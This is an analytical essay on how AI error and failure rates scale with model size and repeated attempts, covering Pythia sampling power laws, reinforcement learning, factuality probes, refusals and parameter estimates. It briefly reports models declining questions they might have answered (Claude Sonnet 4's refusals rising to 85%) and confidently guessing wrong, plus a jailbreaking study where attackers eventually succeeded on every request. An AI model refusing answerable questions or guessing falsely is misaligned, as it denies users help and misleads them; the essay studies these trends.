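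On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He published the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that it is 17 million lines long, probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

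The Riemann proof followed OpenAI's September release of a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same day as the Riemann proof. The Riemann proof is also unusual evidence about coding, because it is a very large program in which a checker can find any invalid step.

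Anthropic does not publish Claude's parameter count, but it cannot be as high as 10^18. Just loading that many parameters at two bytes each would take 25 million H100s, which would cost $750 billion. If the projection is right that α = 3 requires 10^18 parameters, then Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without reaching α = 3.

### Why a proof does not require α above 3

The main reason is that the model in the Survival Game ranks all the candidates once and learns nothing on the way down the list, whereas a mathematician or a program doing research can find the faulty step in a failed proof, keep the rest and try something else. Lean makes this much easier because it checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

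Experiments with AI agents, which act in several steps and observe the results, show the value of such feedback. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed team analysed about 38,000 hours of agents working on 134 real-world tasks. Average performance rose along an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of working time (R² = 0.998). This improvement did not require more parameters. An average over so many tasks can hide some on which the agents made no progress, so the curve does not guarantee improvement on any one task. It does show that trial and error can improve performance in practice even if no one has first established that failure counts have a finite variance.

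The averages behind the threshold also matter less to someone who needs only one success. Suppose the number of complete attempts that fail before one succeeds followed a power law with α = 1.5, well inside the Limited level. The mean number of failures would be infinite. Yet of the problems it missed at first, the system would solve half within two failures and about 92% within 100, and only 0.8% would take more than 10,000. The infinite mean comes from a small number of extremely hard problems, and a user with a limited number of attempts can give up on those. Real attempts at proofs may not follow a power law, and the ranks of individual words can't show whether they do.

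A new proof can also be checked without a reference answer. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to compare against, so a proof counted if Lean accepted it, and any valid proof would have passed.

The episode fits their scheme in one respect, because they expect systems below the Autonomous level to need outside supervision, and Claude had plenty. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof doesn't show that Claude could have managed alone, but it does show that a person, a model and a checker together can solve an extremely hard problem. That makes α = 3 a poor guide to when AI becomes useful for such work. A famous success also can't be used to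 estimate a failure rate, because unsuccessful attempts on other problems rarely make the news.

### Testing the line itself

The fitted line could still be correct. It relates α to size among models of one generation, and we can't infer Claude's α or size from the Riemann proof. Qwen2.5's decay rates might rise with size exactly as the line predicts and still have little bearing on mathematical research.

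Testing the line would require a much larger model with a known parameter count and similar training. With the illustrative α of 1.5 at 72 billion parameters and a slope of 0.02, a dense model ten times as large should have an α of 1.57. If the bend had halved the slope, α should be 1.53. The test would have to measure α to within about 0.01 or 0.02, and a small improvement in the training data could easily change α by more than that.

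Existing open models are a poor substitute. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same illustrative line predicts an α of 1.60 from the total count of 1.6 trillion parameters and 1.49 from the active count of 49 billion. A measured α between those values could support either count, and one outside them might reflect DeepSeek's data and training methods, which differ from Alibaba's.

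## Repeated attempts: the Pythia family on mathematics problems

A more direct way to count failures is to give a model the same question repeatedly. Language models choose each token partly at random, so a new attempt usually differs from the last. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 independent attempts at each of 128 problems from MATH, the collection of competition problems that Zhan and colleagues also used. An attempt succeeded if its final answer was correct. The failure count X therefore comes directly from the attempts, without any ranking.

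The usual summary of such data is pass@k, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts. For the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, it rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, fitted a curve to these data for seven of the eight Pythia sizes:

−log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b).

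The logarithm is natural, a sets the starting level, and the repeated-sampling exponent b says how quickly extra attempts pay off.

### Why exponential curves add up to a power law

If a model has a chance p of solving a particular problem on each attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, this is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Each extra attempt multiplies the chance by 0.99, so it falls exponentially, which in the long run is much faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this pattern on the individual MATH problems, but found that the average over all 128 problems followed a power law.

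The difference comes from problems that the model almost never solves. Imagine a test in which half the problems have a 10% chance of success per attempt, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on. On average, 65% of the problems remain unsolved after 10 attempts, 33% after 100, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. By the time the model has solved nearly all of one group, most of the unsolved problems are in harder groups. Each tenfold increase in attempts halves the unsolved share, which is a power law with b = 0.3, because 10^(−0.3) is 0.5.

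The general derivation replaces the groups with a smooth distribution. Let f(p) be the density of success chances across problems. The unsolved share after k attempts is

∫ (1 − p)^k · f(p) dp, from p = 0 to 1.

For large k, only values of p near zero contribute, and there (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). If f(p) is C·p^(b−1) near zero, substituting u = kp gives

C·k^(−b) · ∫ u^(b−1)·e^(−u) du = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b).

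The remaining integral is the gamma function Γ(b), which does not depend on k, so the unsolved share falls as k^(−b). When that share is small, it almost equals −log(pass@k), so the fitted curve has the same exponent.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, failures averaged over a test follow a power law with exponent b if and only if the share of problems with a success chance below t shrinks as t^b for small t. If b is 0.37, 43% of the problems below a small t are also below a tenth of t, compared with 64% if b is 0.19. A smaller b therefore means that more of the hard problems are nearly hopeless.

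The theorem also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in a separate experiment on jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with harmful requests). Attackers made up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests, and the share of requests on which they had not yet succeeded fell faster than a power law. They eventually succeeded on every request, so there was no group of requests with a very low chance of success per attempt to slow the decline.

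### The Pythia results

The table gives the fitted values of a and b and the success rates the curves imply. For the largest model, for example, 10,000^(−0.370) is 0.033, and multiplying by 4.113 gives 0.136. The implied success rate within 10,000 attempts is therefore e^(−0.136), or 87%.

| Pythia model | a | b | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 8.026 | 0.194 | 0.03% | 26% |
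| 160M | 6.591 | 0.280 | 0.14% | 61% |
| 410M | 5.524 | 0.286 | 0.40% | 67% |
| 1B | 5.452 | 0.315 | 0.43% | 74% |
| 2.8B | 4.104 | 0.336 | 1.7% | 83% |
| 6.9B | 4.255 | 0.348 | 1.4% | 84% |
| 12B | 4.113 | 0.370 | 1.6% | 87% |

Increasing model size reduces failures much more when the models get many attempts at each problem. From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, the failure rate on a single attempt falls only from 99.97% to 98.4%, while the share of problems still unsolved after 10,000 attempts falls from 74% to 13%.

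The curves are approximate. For the 160M model, they imply success rates of 0.14% and 61%, while the measured rates are 0.27% and 57%. A twofold error at one attempt is enough to hide real progress, so the flat stretch between 2.8 and 12 billion parameters in the one-attempt column is weak evidence that improvement stopped. The exponent b rises at every step, but almost half of the total rise occurs between the two smallest models. Over the other six steps, it rises from 0.280 to 0.370 while model size grows 75-fold.

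Brown and colleagues describe the effect of size differently. When they plotted success against the logarithm of k, curves from one family looked like copies of each other, shifted sideways. If the shift were exact, a larger model would need the same fraction of the smaller model's attempts at every level of success, and b would be the same for all sizes. With the fitted values, however, the fraction changes. The 12B model needs about 2 attempts to match what the 70M model achieves in 100, which is a 50th as many, but only about 20 to match what the 70M model achieves in 10,000, which is a 500th as many. Since both descriptions are approximate, the rise in b is weaker evidence than it appears from the column of fitted values.

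Some of the successes may also be lucky guesses, because only the final answer counts. A program that printed random whole numbers from 1 to 100 would almost certainly hit any answer in that range within 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning in 105 solutions with correct final answers by hand and found 96 valid, but those came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much stronger model, on the easier GSM8K problems. All the Pythia models scored zero on the programming problems in CodeContests, where guessing is hopeless because a program must pass a series of tests. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia saw too little code in training, but the result is also consistent with Pythia guessing on MATH.

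### Converting b to the failure decay rate

The exponent b and the failure decay rate α describe the same kind of tail. Neither Schaeffer and colleagues nor Zhan and colleagues give the conversion, but it takes only one step. X is at least k exactly when the first k attempts all fail, so P(X ≥ k) is the unsolved share after k attempts. If P(X ≥ k) ∝ k^(−b), then

P(X = k) = P(X ≥ k) − P(X ≥ k + 1) ∝ k^(−b) − (k + 1)^(−b) ≈ b·k^(−b−1).

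By definition P(X = k) ∝ k^(−α), so

α = b + 1.

The thresholds α = 2 and α = 3 therefore correspond to b = 1 and b = 2. The seven Pythia models have α between 1.19 and 1.37, so all are well within the Limited level.

The mean number of failures is finite only if b is above 1, which also follows from the success chances. A problem with success chance p takes (1 − p)/p failures on average, or 99 if p is 1% and 9,999 if p is 0.01%. When b is 1 or less, problems with tiny values of p are common enough to make the average across problems infinite. The average for a real test of 128 problems is finite unless the model has no chance of solving at least one of them, and ten thousand attempts are too few to distinguish a chance of zero from one in a million.

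The conversion is accurate only at large numbers of attempts, where most problems have been solved and −log(pass@k) is close to the unsolved share. Around 10,000 attempts, the fitted curve for the 12B model implies a local α of 1.32, close to its limit of 1.37. The 70M model still has three-quarters of the problems unsolved at that point, and its local α is 0.93, against a limit of 1.19. The choice of range matters just as much for a single model. The curve for the 12B model also gives an α of about 0.93 between 10 and 100 failures, the range Zhan and colleagues used for their fits.

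### What ranking and sampling measure

Even with the exponents in the same units, ranking and sampling count failures differently. A ranked list contains each candidate once, so a wrong answer counts as at most one failure. In repeated sampling, a model can give the same wrong answer thousands of times, and each counts as a failure. If the right answer is the model's second choice, ranking gives one failure, whatever the answer's probability. Sampling gives an average of 2.3 failures before the first correct answer if that probability is 30%, and 9,999 if it is 0.01%.

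For the same list of candidates, the ranking count is never higher than the average sampling count. If the right answer has probability p, every candidate ranked above it has probability at least p. The probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1/p − 1 candidates can rank above it, which is also the average number of failed samples before the first right answer. A model that gives a wrong answer very high probability therefore looks much better in a ranking test than in repeated sampling.

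The two studies also set different tasks. Zhan and colleagues gave the model the preceding human working. Brown and colleagues set a harder task by requiring the model to write a complete solution itself, but they graded more leniently, accepting any route to the right answer. The α of 1.2 to 1.4 for Pythia and the value near 2 for the best models in the ranking test are therefore not directly comparable.

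Repeated sampling is closer to how people use models, provided there is a way to check the answers. A proof checker can do this for formal mathematics, and tests can do it less perfectly for code. Without such a tool, more attempts soon stop helping the user. Increasing Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts on MATH from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the correct answers by majority vote or with a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, their best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

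With both methods, however, the benefit of larger models looks greater when they get more tries. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) measures how often the right next token is among a model's top candidates. For Pythia on legal text, the negative logarithm of that share falls with model size, with an exponent of 0.074 for the top candidate alone, 0.115 for the top 10 and 0.147 for the top 100. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025), which sampled answers to GSM8K problems, found a similar pattern for training compute, the total number of calculations used in training. As the number of tries, k, grew, the exponent linking compute to −log(pass@k) rose from 0.12 to 0.38. A slope of failure against size or compute is therefore incomplete unless it is reported with the number of tries.

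### The tail depends on the problems

The heavy tail in the Pythia results reflects the choice of problems as well as the ability of the models. For example, a model whose success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 would solve half the problems on the first try, yet b would be 1, α would be 2 and the average failure count would be infinite. Removing the hardest 1% of problems, those with a success chance below 1%, would leave the model unchanged but cut the expected unsolved share after 1,000 attempts from about one in 1,000 to one in 23 million. The decline would also become exponential.

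Mistakes in a test can also produce part of the tail. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed to solve only one of the 128 GSM8K problems in 10,000 attempts, and the answer key was wrong for that problem. When Brown and colleagues tested CodeContests solutions already listed as correct, at least some solutions failed for 35 of 122 problems. Even one problem that no answer can pass makes the failure curve level off above zero, so the average failure count is infinite for every model.

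Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common in this research partly because people design tests whose problems vary widely in difficulty. They also suspect selection bias, since a clean power law attracts more attention than an irregular curve. If they are right, another test could have a different tail even for the same models.

Improving the model should still make the tail thinner, at least up to a point. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a simplified system in which failures come from the model's own error and from randomness in the target it has to predict. Each source has its own tail exponent, and the smaller exponent determines how failures fall after many attempts. More training data increases the exponent for the model's error, so the curve gets steeper until the other exponent is the smaller one. Beyond that point, training still lowers the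 failure rate but no longer changes the slope.

Levi's system is a linear model that predicts numbers, and Levi varies the amount of training data instead of the number of parameters. The result supports the idea of a ceiling but doesn't show where one would be for language models. If language models behave similarly, b and α would stop rising with size on any fixed set of problems with this kind of irreducible difficulty.

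### Newer models and reinforcement learning

The Pythia measurement is hard to repeat cleanly on other model families. Schaeffer and colleagues needed models of many sizes for their GSM8K study, with saved copies from different stages of training and the number of training tokens for each copy. Pythia was the only public family they knew of that had all three. Llama 3 and Qwen 3 had either too few saved copies or undisclosed token counts.

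Their study extended the range down to 14 million parameters and fitted a separate curve for each number of attempts. For one attempt, the curve levelled off at about 13% success as training compute increased. This plateau probably reflects Pythia's training or the shape of the fitted curve. It can't be a limit of the test, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 84 of 128 GSM8K problems at least three-quarters of the time. With about 100 attempts or more, the plateau disappeared and a plain power law fitted the data.

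Small models succeed so rarely on the first try that single attempts reveal almost no trend, which is why many attempts help here. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same difficulty by giving models hints. In one version, a stronger model that has seen the worked solution influences the choice of each token, and the researchers vary the strength of its influence. They tested this on Delphi, a newer set of open models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters. They predicted the largest model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points, using only models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. A forecast from the same models without hints missed by 13 points. The method predicts ordinary success rates, not b, but it would suit newer families in which 10,000 attempts per problem are too expensive.

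*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) combines training compute C and the number of attempts k in one formula. Its log C·log k term lets the slope against k change with compute, as the rising b in the Pythia table would require. However, the derivation assumes every attempt has the same chance of success, so failures should fall exponentially with k. A power law over many attempts requires the chance of success to vary between problems, which the derivation leaves out.

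For reasoning models, the main question is how reinforcement learning affects performance on problems they rarely solve. Earlier studies found that its advantage faded quickly as the number of attempts increased. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) reports gains over a wide range of attempt counts, in tests with 1,024 attempts per problem. The gains were largest when the model first trained on solutions written with the help of reference answers. This training made it more likely to solve hard problems.

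Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) measured the exponent b in *Don't Let Gains FADE*. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an open mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, to fix real software problems. On the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, b was 0.39 before the training. A common form of reinforcement learning reduced it to 0.34, while two variants that gave more weight to hard problems left it at 0.37 and 0.39. Decugis and colleagues point out that these are slopes over the measured range of k, and the true tail could differ.

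They explain the drop by tracking the odds of success on each problem, p/(1 − p). If training multiplies the odds by the same factor on every problem, success rises at every k but b stays the same. But standard reinforcement learning helped most on problems the model could already solve fairly often. For small p, it changed p to roughly a constant times p^1.23. The share of problems below a given success chance then shrinks more slowly as that chance approaches zero, and b should fall to about 0.39/1.23 = 0.32, close to the measured 0.34.

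Standard training lowered the failure decay rate α from about 1.39 to 1.34, although it was meant to make single attempts succeed more often and mainly did so. A user who takes the first answer would prefer the trained model, but ranking the models by α would put it lower. The Qwen model's α before training was also close to the 1.37 of Pythia 12B on MATH, even though Qwen's single-attempt success rate was then about 44% on its benchmark and Pythia's was below 2%.

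## Single-attempt error rates in released model families

Most tests give a model one attempt at each question, which yields its failure rate ε. Measuring ε at several model sizes yields the error exponent β. Several 2026 studies measured β in openly released model families, and their values differ widely, partly because the models differ and partly because the researchers counted different things as errors.

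### True and false statements

Wu and Wei trained probes to tell true statements from false ones by reading a model's internal activity. The statements come in pairs that differ only in the answer. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the false version has "United States Marine Corps" instead. The pairs cover 37 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and political parties. For each model, they used up to a million labelled statements for training and 36,000 others for testing.

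| Family | Number of sizes | Largest ÷ smallest | β (90% interval) | Growth in size that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.405 (0.375–0.434) | 5.5 times |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.335 (0.290–0.377) | 7.9 times |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.216 (0.205–0.225) | 25 times |
| OLMo 3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.174 (0.132–0.219) | 54 times |
| Ministral 3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.104 (0.066–0.140) | 780 times |

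The intervals reflect only the variation between repeated trainings of the probe, so they understate the uncertainty, especially for families with only two or three sizes. Wu and Wei compared each family with groups of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models that cover a similar range of sizes. Only Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 had slopes outside the range of slopes for those groups, and both were steeper.

The exponent also depends on the probe and the number of labelled examples used to train it. The figures above come from a probe that reads every layer at every token. A simpler probe, which reads only one layer at the last token, gave 0.28 for Qwen2.5, more than 25% higher, and 0.055 for Ministral 3, almost 50% lower. Larger models need fewer examples to reach their lowest error, so a smaller training set puts small models at a disadvantage. With 10,000 examples instead of a million, Wu and Wei's fitted formula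 implies an exponent of about 0.26 for Qwen2.5.

One advantage of probes for comparing model sizes is that they always give a score, even when a model would decline to answer. But they measure how easily a classifier can identify falsehood from the model's internal representations, and a model may still output a false statement that its probe would have detected.

### Factual claims in long answers

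In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) counted false claims in model-written text. The study mainly tested six Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with smaller sets of OLMo 3 and Llama 3 models as a check. The models wrote short biographies, answers to open-ended questions, and descriptions of things that real users had asked chatbots about. Claude split each response into separate claims and checked them, using web search for the biographies and answers and a fixed collection of web pages for the descriptions.

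Chakrabarti fitted a curve to the chance of an unsupported claim at each point in an answer. At the start of a biography, the error rate fell by a factor of 7.0, from 97.0% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 13.8% in the largest. But errors became more common as an answer went on. The relative increase from start to end was 5.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 230% for the largest, about 39 times as much. Chakrabarti concludes from this that "bigger language models are less reliable".

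That conclusion depends on measuring the increase as a fraction of the starting rate. A 90% error rate can rise by only 11% before every claim is wrong, while a 13.8% rate can rise sevenfold. In absolute terms, the same figures imply that the error rate at the end of a biography is about 95% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 45% for the largest. The largest model is more reliable throughout the answer, although its advantage shrinks.

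A fairer measure is the odds of an error, the ratio of unsupported to supported claims, because odds have no upper limit. From the start of a biography to the end, the fitted odds rose by a factor of 2.3 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 5.9 for the 4-billion one and 5.2 for the largest. On the open-ended questions, the factors were 2.1, 2.7 and 3.1. Larger Qwen3 models therefore seem to deteriorate faster, but by perhaps a factor of two, and most of the change occurs below 4 billion parameters. In OLMo 3, the trend on biographies was the opposite.

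The exponent β also depends on which claims are included. The table shows β calculated from only the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, first for claims at the start of an answer and then for the whole answer.

| Test | Errors at the start | β | Errors in the whole answer | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 97.0% → 13.8% | 0.49 | 91.3% → 34.9% | 0.24 |
| Open-ended questions | 63.0% → 11.1% | 0.44 | 62.9% → 24.8% | 0.23 |
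| Topics from real chats | 89.0% → 45.0% | 0.17 | 83.5% → 62.9% | 0.07 |

On every test, the exponent for the whole answer is at most about half the exponent for its opening. The topics from real chats gave the flattest slopes, and half of them had no Wikipedia page. The starting rates are estimates from a fitted curve and depend on the fitting method. A straight-line fit to the biographies gives a fall from 90.4% to 20.3%, which lowers the first exponent from 0.49 to 0.38.

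Errors also came in clusters, more so in the larger model. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the chance of an error right after a supported claim fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the 8-billion-parameter model. The chance of an error right after another error fell only from 80% to 50%.

Claude's labels are a possible weak point, because Chakrabarti did not have people check a sample of them. Another is that 7 of the 64 biographies by the largest model and 9 by the 14-billion-parameter model contained no factual claims, compared with 0 to 2 for each of the three smallest sizes. If the larger models declined to write about the most obscure people, part of their lower error rate came from skipping the hardest questions.

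### Wrong answers, refusals and guesses

When a model may decline to answer, different definitions of failure can give opposite trends. Let C be the share of questions it answers correctly, W the share it answers wrongly, and R the share it declines. The two models in this table are invented.

| Measure | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, C | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong, W | 30% | 40% |
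| Declined, R | 50% | 10% |
| Not answered correctly, W + R | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong answers among attempts, W/(C + W) | 60% | 44% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly, W/(W + R) | 38% | 80% |

The large model gives more correct answers, and a larger share of its answers are right. It also gives more wrong answers in total, because it attempts almost every question. As size increased, W + R would fall but W would rise. W + R suits a user who wants as many correct answers as possible, while W suits one for whom a wrong answer is much worse than none.

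*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) reported that larger models were more capable but also gave confident wrong answers. Later measurements suggest that how often a model guesses depends heavily on how developers train it to respond, and need not rise with size.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 201 models about facts of varying obscurity and calculated the guessing rate W/(W + R), the last measure in the table, on the hardest questions. When they did not give the right answer, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini guessed 98% to 99% of the time, while the small models of the next generation, GPT-5 mini and nano, guessed 3% to 4% of the time. The rate was 89% to 97% for Google's smaller Gemma models and averaged 11% for Anthropic's Claude models.

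Guessing rates also vary among strong models, even those from the same company. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 35%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 10%. Among Claude models, Li found rates as low as 3% in versions that reason in writing before they answer, and up to 28% in leading versions that do not.

Suppose two models each answer 60% of the questions correctly, but one has a guessing rate of 35% and the other a rate of 10%. The first gives wrong answers to 14% of all questions and the second to 4%, and the difference comes entirely from the second model declining to answer more often. With an error exponent of 0.3, reducing errors that much through scale alone would take a model with about 65 times as many parameters.

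A more cautious model may also decline questions it could have answered correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 72.6% of Li's questions correctly, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, answered 51.1%. Refusals on one of the harder sets rose from 15% to 85% between the two models. Li attributes most of the drop to refusals, but nobody can tell from the answers alone whether Sonnet 4 could have answered the questions it refused. If refusals count as failures (W + R), Sonnet 4 has a much higher failure rate than its predecessor, even if it could have answered just as many questions correctly.

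### How serious the errors are

A slightly wrong date and an invented court case count equally toward a failure rate. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 open models 10,000 factual questions and had other language models score each answer for severity. A score of 0 meant a correct answer, 1 a wrong detail, 2 a wrong claim that a reader would probably rely on, and 4 a largely invented answer.

Wang borrowed a method from seismology, where the number of earthquakes of at least a given magnitude falls along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The steeper a model's line, the rarer its severe errors are compared with mild ones. Among the 14 dense models, larger ones tended to have shallower lines. The rank correlation between size and steepness, which would be −1 if every larger model had a shallower line, was −0.56 with automated scores and −0.86 with human raters' scores. Wang concludes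 that larger models make fewer small slips, but that a larger share of their remaining errors are serious fabrications.

However, Wang let the line's starting point on the severity scale vary from model to model. When every line starts at a severity of 1.5, the correlation reverses to +0.84, which means that severe errors are relatively rarer in larger models. The original fits for Gemma 2 27B and Seed-OSS 36B, which had the two shallowest lines among the dense models, included all errors, even trivial ones. The fits for most other models included only the more serious errors, so the slopes describe different parts of the scale.

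The same problem affects Wang's leading example of two models with equal accuracy and different severity. DeepSeek V3.2 and Ministral 14B both had an error rate of 58.6%, and DeepSeek's line was much shallower. Yet both models made errors scoring 3 or more at practically the same measured rate, about 4,260 per million questions.

Direct counts avoid the choice of line. These come from the automated scores on a subset of 4,000 questions.

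| Model | Answers with any error | Answers scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.7% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.1% | 0.85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.0% | 0.58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 0.98% |

At face value, larger models in both families make more errors but far fewer severe ones, which is the opposite of the headline result. The scoring could explain much of this, though. Each answer was meant to receive two scores, but for several of the smaller models the second judge often failed to respond. An answer counts as an error if its average score is above zero, so adding a second judge makes an error more likely to be recorded. If each judge independently faulted 40% of answers, the error rate would be 40% with one judge and 64% with two, which is close to the jump in Gemma 3. Real judges agree more often than independent ones would, so the effect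 should be smaller. Averaging also makes extreme scores rarer, since a 3 and a 2 become 2.5.

Human raters also sorted a sample of errors by type. Mild errors were mostly facts the model got slightly wrong, whereas 39% of severe errors were inventions. Inventions made up 29% of errors in models with at least 24 billion parameters, compared with 22% across all models. This partly supports Wang's interpretation, but the sample had only about 35 answers per model and deliberately covered every level of severity, so its proportions don't reflect what users would encounter. The direction of the trend remains unsettled. Until someone scores all sizes with the same judges and cutoff, a lower failure rate in larger models is weak evidence that the worst errors also become rarer.

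### Knowledge of facts and parameter count

Factual questions are a natural test for an effect of size, because a model has to store a fact such as a museum's founding year in its parameters and cannot work it out by reasoning. Li cites earlier experiments that estimated a capacity of roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Li's 1,400 questions cover seven levels of obscurity, from capital cities to the research fields of little-known computer scientists.

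Across 93 open models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose linearly with the logarithm of parameter count, by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size (R² = 0.91). The fitted line gives failure rates of about 76% at 1 billion parameters, 60% at 10 billion, 44% at 100 billion and 28% at 1 trillion. Failures do not follow a power law, because each tenfold increase removes the same number of points from a smaller total. The local exponent β therefore rises from 0.10 between 1 and 10 billion parameters to 0.20 between 100 billion and 1 trillion. The line would reach zero failures at about 60 trillion parameters, but it must level off before then unless models can learn every obscure fact in the test.

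The slope also depends partly on the mix of questions. A tenfold increase in size added 7 points on the easiest level, 30 on the fourth and only 2 on the hardest. Small models already answer most of the easy questions correctly, and even the largest answer few of the hardest. Adding more questions from the middle levels would make the overall line steeper without any change in the models.

At a given model size, factual recall seems to have improved little over time, unlike reasoning. After accounting for parameter count, Li found that recall rose by 0.13 points per month of release date, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The corresponding gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was 2 points a month. Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's analysis for a critical post, *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, and got the same result for recall after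 controlling for developer and model family. Fitting one line to many model families is therefore more defensible for recall of obscure facts than for reasoning, where the line would mix the effect of size with the effect of years of better training.

#### Total or active parameters

For mixture-of-experts models, N can be either total or active parameters. In the first version of Li's paper, total parameters accounted for 79% of the variation in these models' factual scores (R² = 0.79) and active parameters for 51%. In a revised version, with different scoring and fewer questions, the figures are 67% and 41%. Total parameters would be expected to predict the scores better if facts are spread over all the experts, including those that a given token does not use.

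Benjamin and Lawrence point out that the gap in R² exaggerates the difference between total and active parameters. Most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range lowers R² even when the relation is just as close. For models left out of the fit, the size estimates from Li's original regression were typically off by a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones. Benjamin and Lawrence still accept the conclusion, because a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones performed like a dense model with 600 billion parameters rather than one with 37 billion.

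Total parameter count is therefore a better predictor of recall than active parameter count. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, Li's line predicts 75% correct from the total count of 1.6 trillion but only 51% from the active count of 49 billion. The test covers only stored facts, so it does not show which count is better for mathematics or coding, where computation per token may matter more.

#### The estimate for GPT-5.5

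Li also used the line in reverse to estimate closed models' sizes from their scores. The first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence traced much of that figure to the treatment of wrong answers.

The original scoring gave one point for a correct answer, zero for a refusal and minus one for a wrong answer. Small models guess often, so their scores on the harder levels were negative. According to the paper, these scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This raised the average for models below 1 billion parameters from −0.39 to about 0.05, but for models above 500 billion only from 0.51 to 0.57. The adjustment therefore flattened the line relating score to parameter count, so that a gain of 0.1 points corresponded to 4.8 times as many parameters, compared with 2.3 times without it.

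Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in and expected Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have capes of that name. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. They take the change as evidence that the method is too sensitive to its details, and do not present the new figure as the model's true size.

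Li responded by dropping the penalty for wrong answers and removing 89 questions. The revised estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That interval may be too narrow, since Li says estimates above 1 trillion are based on very few open models of that size. Three seemingly defensible ways of scoring the same test have produced estimates that differ by more than a factor of six, for a model only a few times larger than the largest in the fit.

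### Other differences between the sizes in a family

Even when failure is clearly defined and parameters are counted correctly, a plot of failure rate against size does not show other differences between released models, such as the amount of training text per parameter. The smallest Qwen2 model was trained on about 24,000 tokens per parameter and the largest on about 100. In Gemma 2, the ratio fell from roughly 1,000 to 480 as size increased, even though the larger models were trained on more text in total. If the smallest model is closer to the best performance its size allows, the measured slope will be flatter than the slope due to size alone.

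Distillation can also flatten the line, because a small model that learns to imitate a larger one may make fewer errors than it would after ordinary training. The effect is strongest in families that cover a narrow range of sizes. Suppose distillation cut the smallest model's error by 10% and left the largest model's unchanged. Measured between those two models, β would drop by about 0.02 in a family as wide as Qwen2.5, but by 0.08 in one as narrow as Ministral 3. Adding 0.08 to Ministral 3's β of 0.104 would bring it close to Qwen2.5's 0.216, so Mistral's use of distillation could account for most of the gap.

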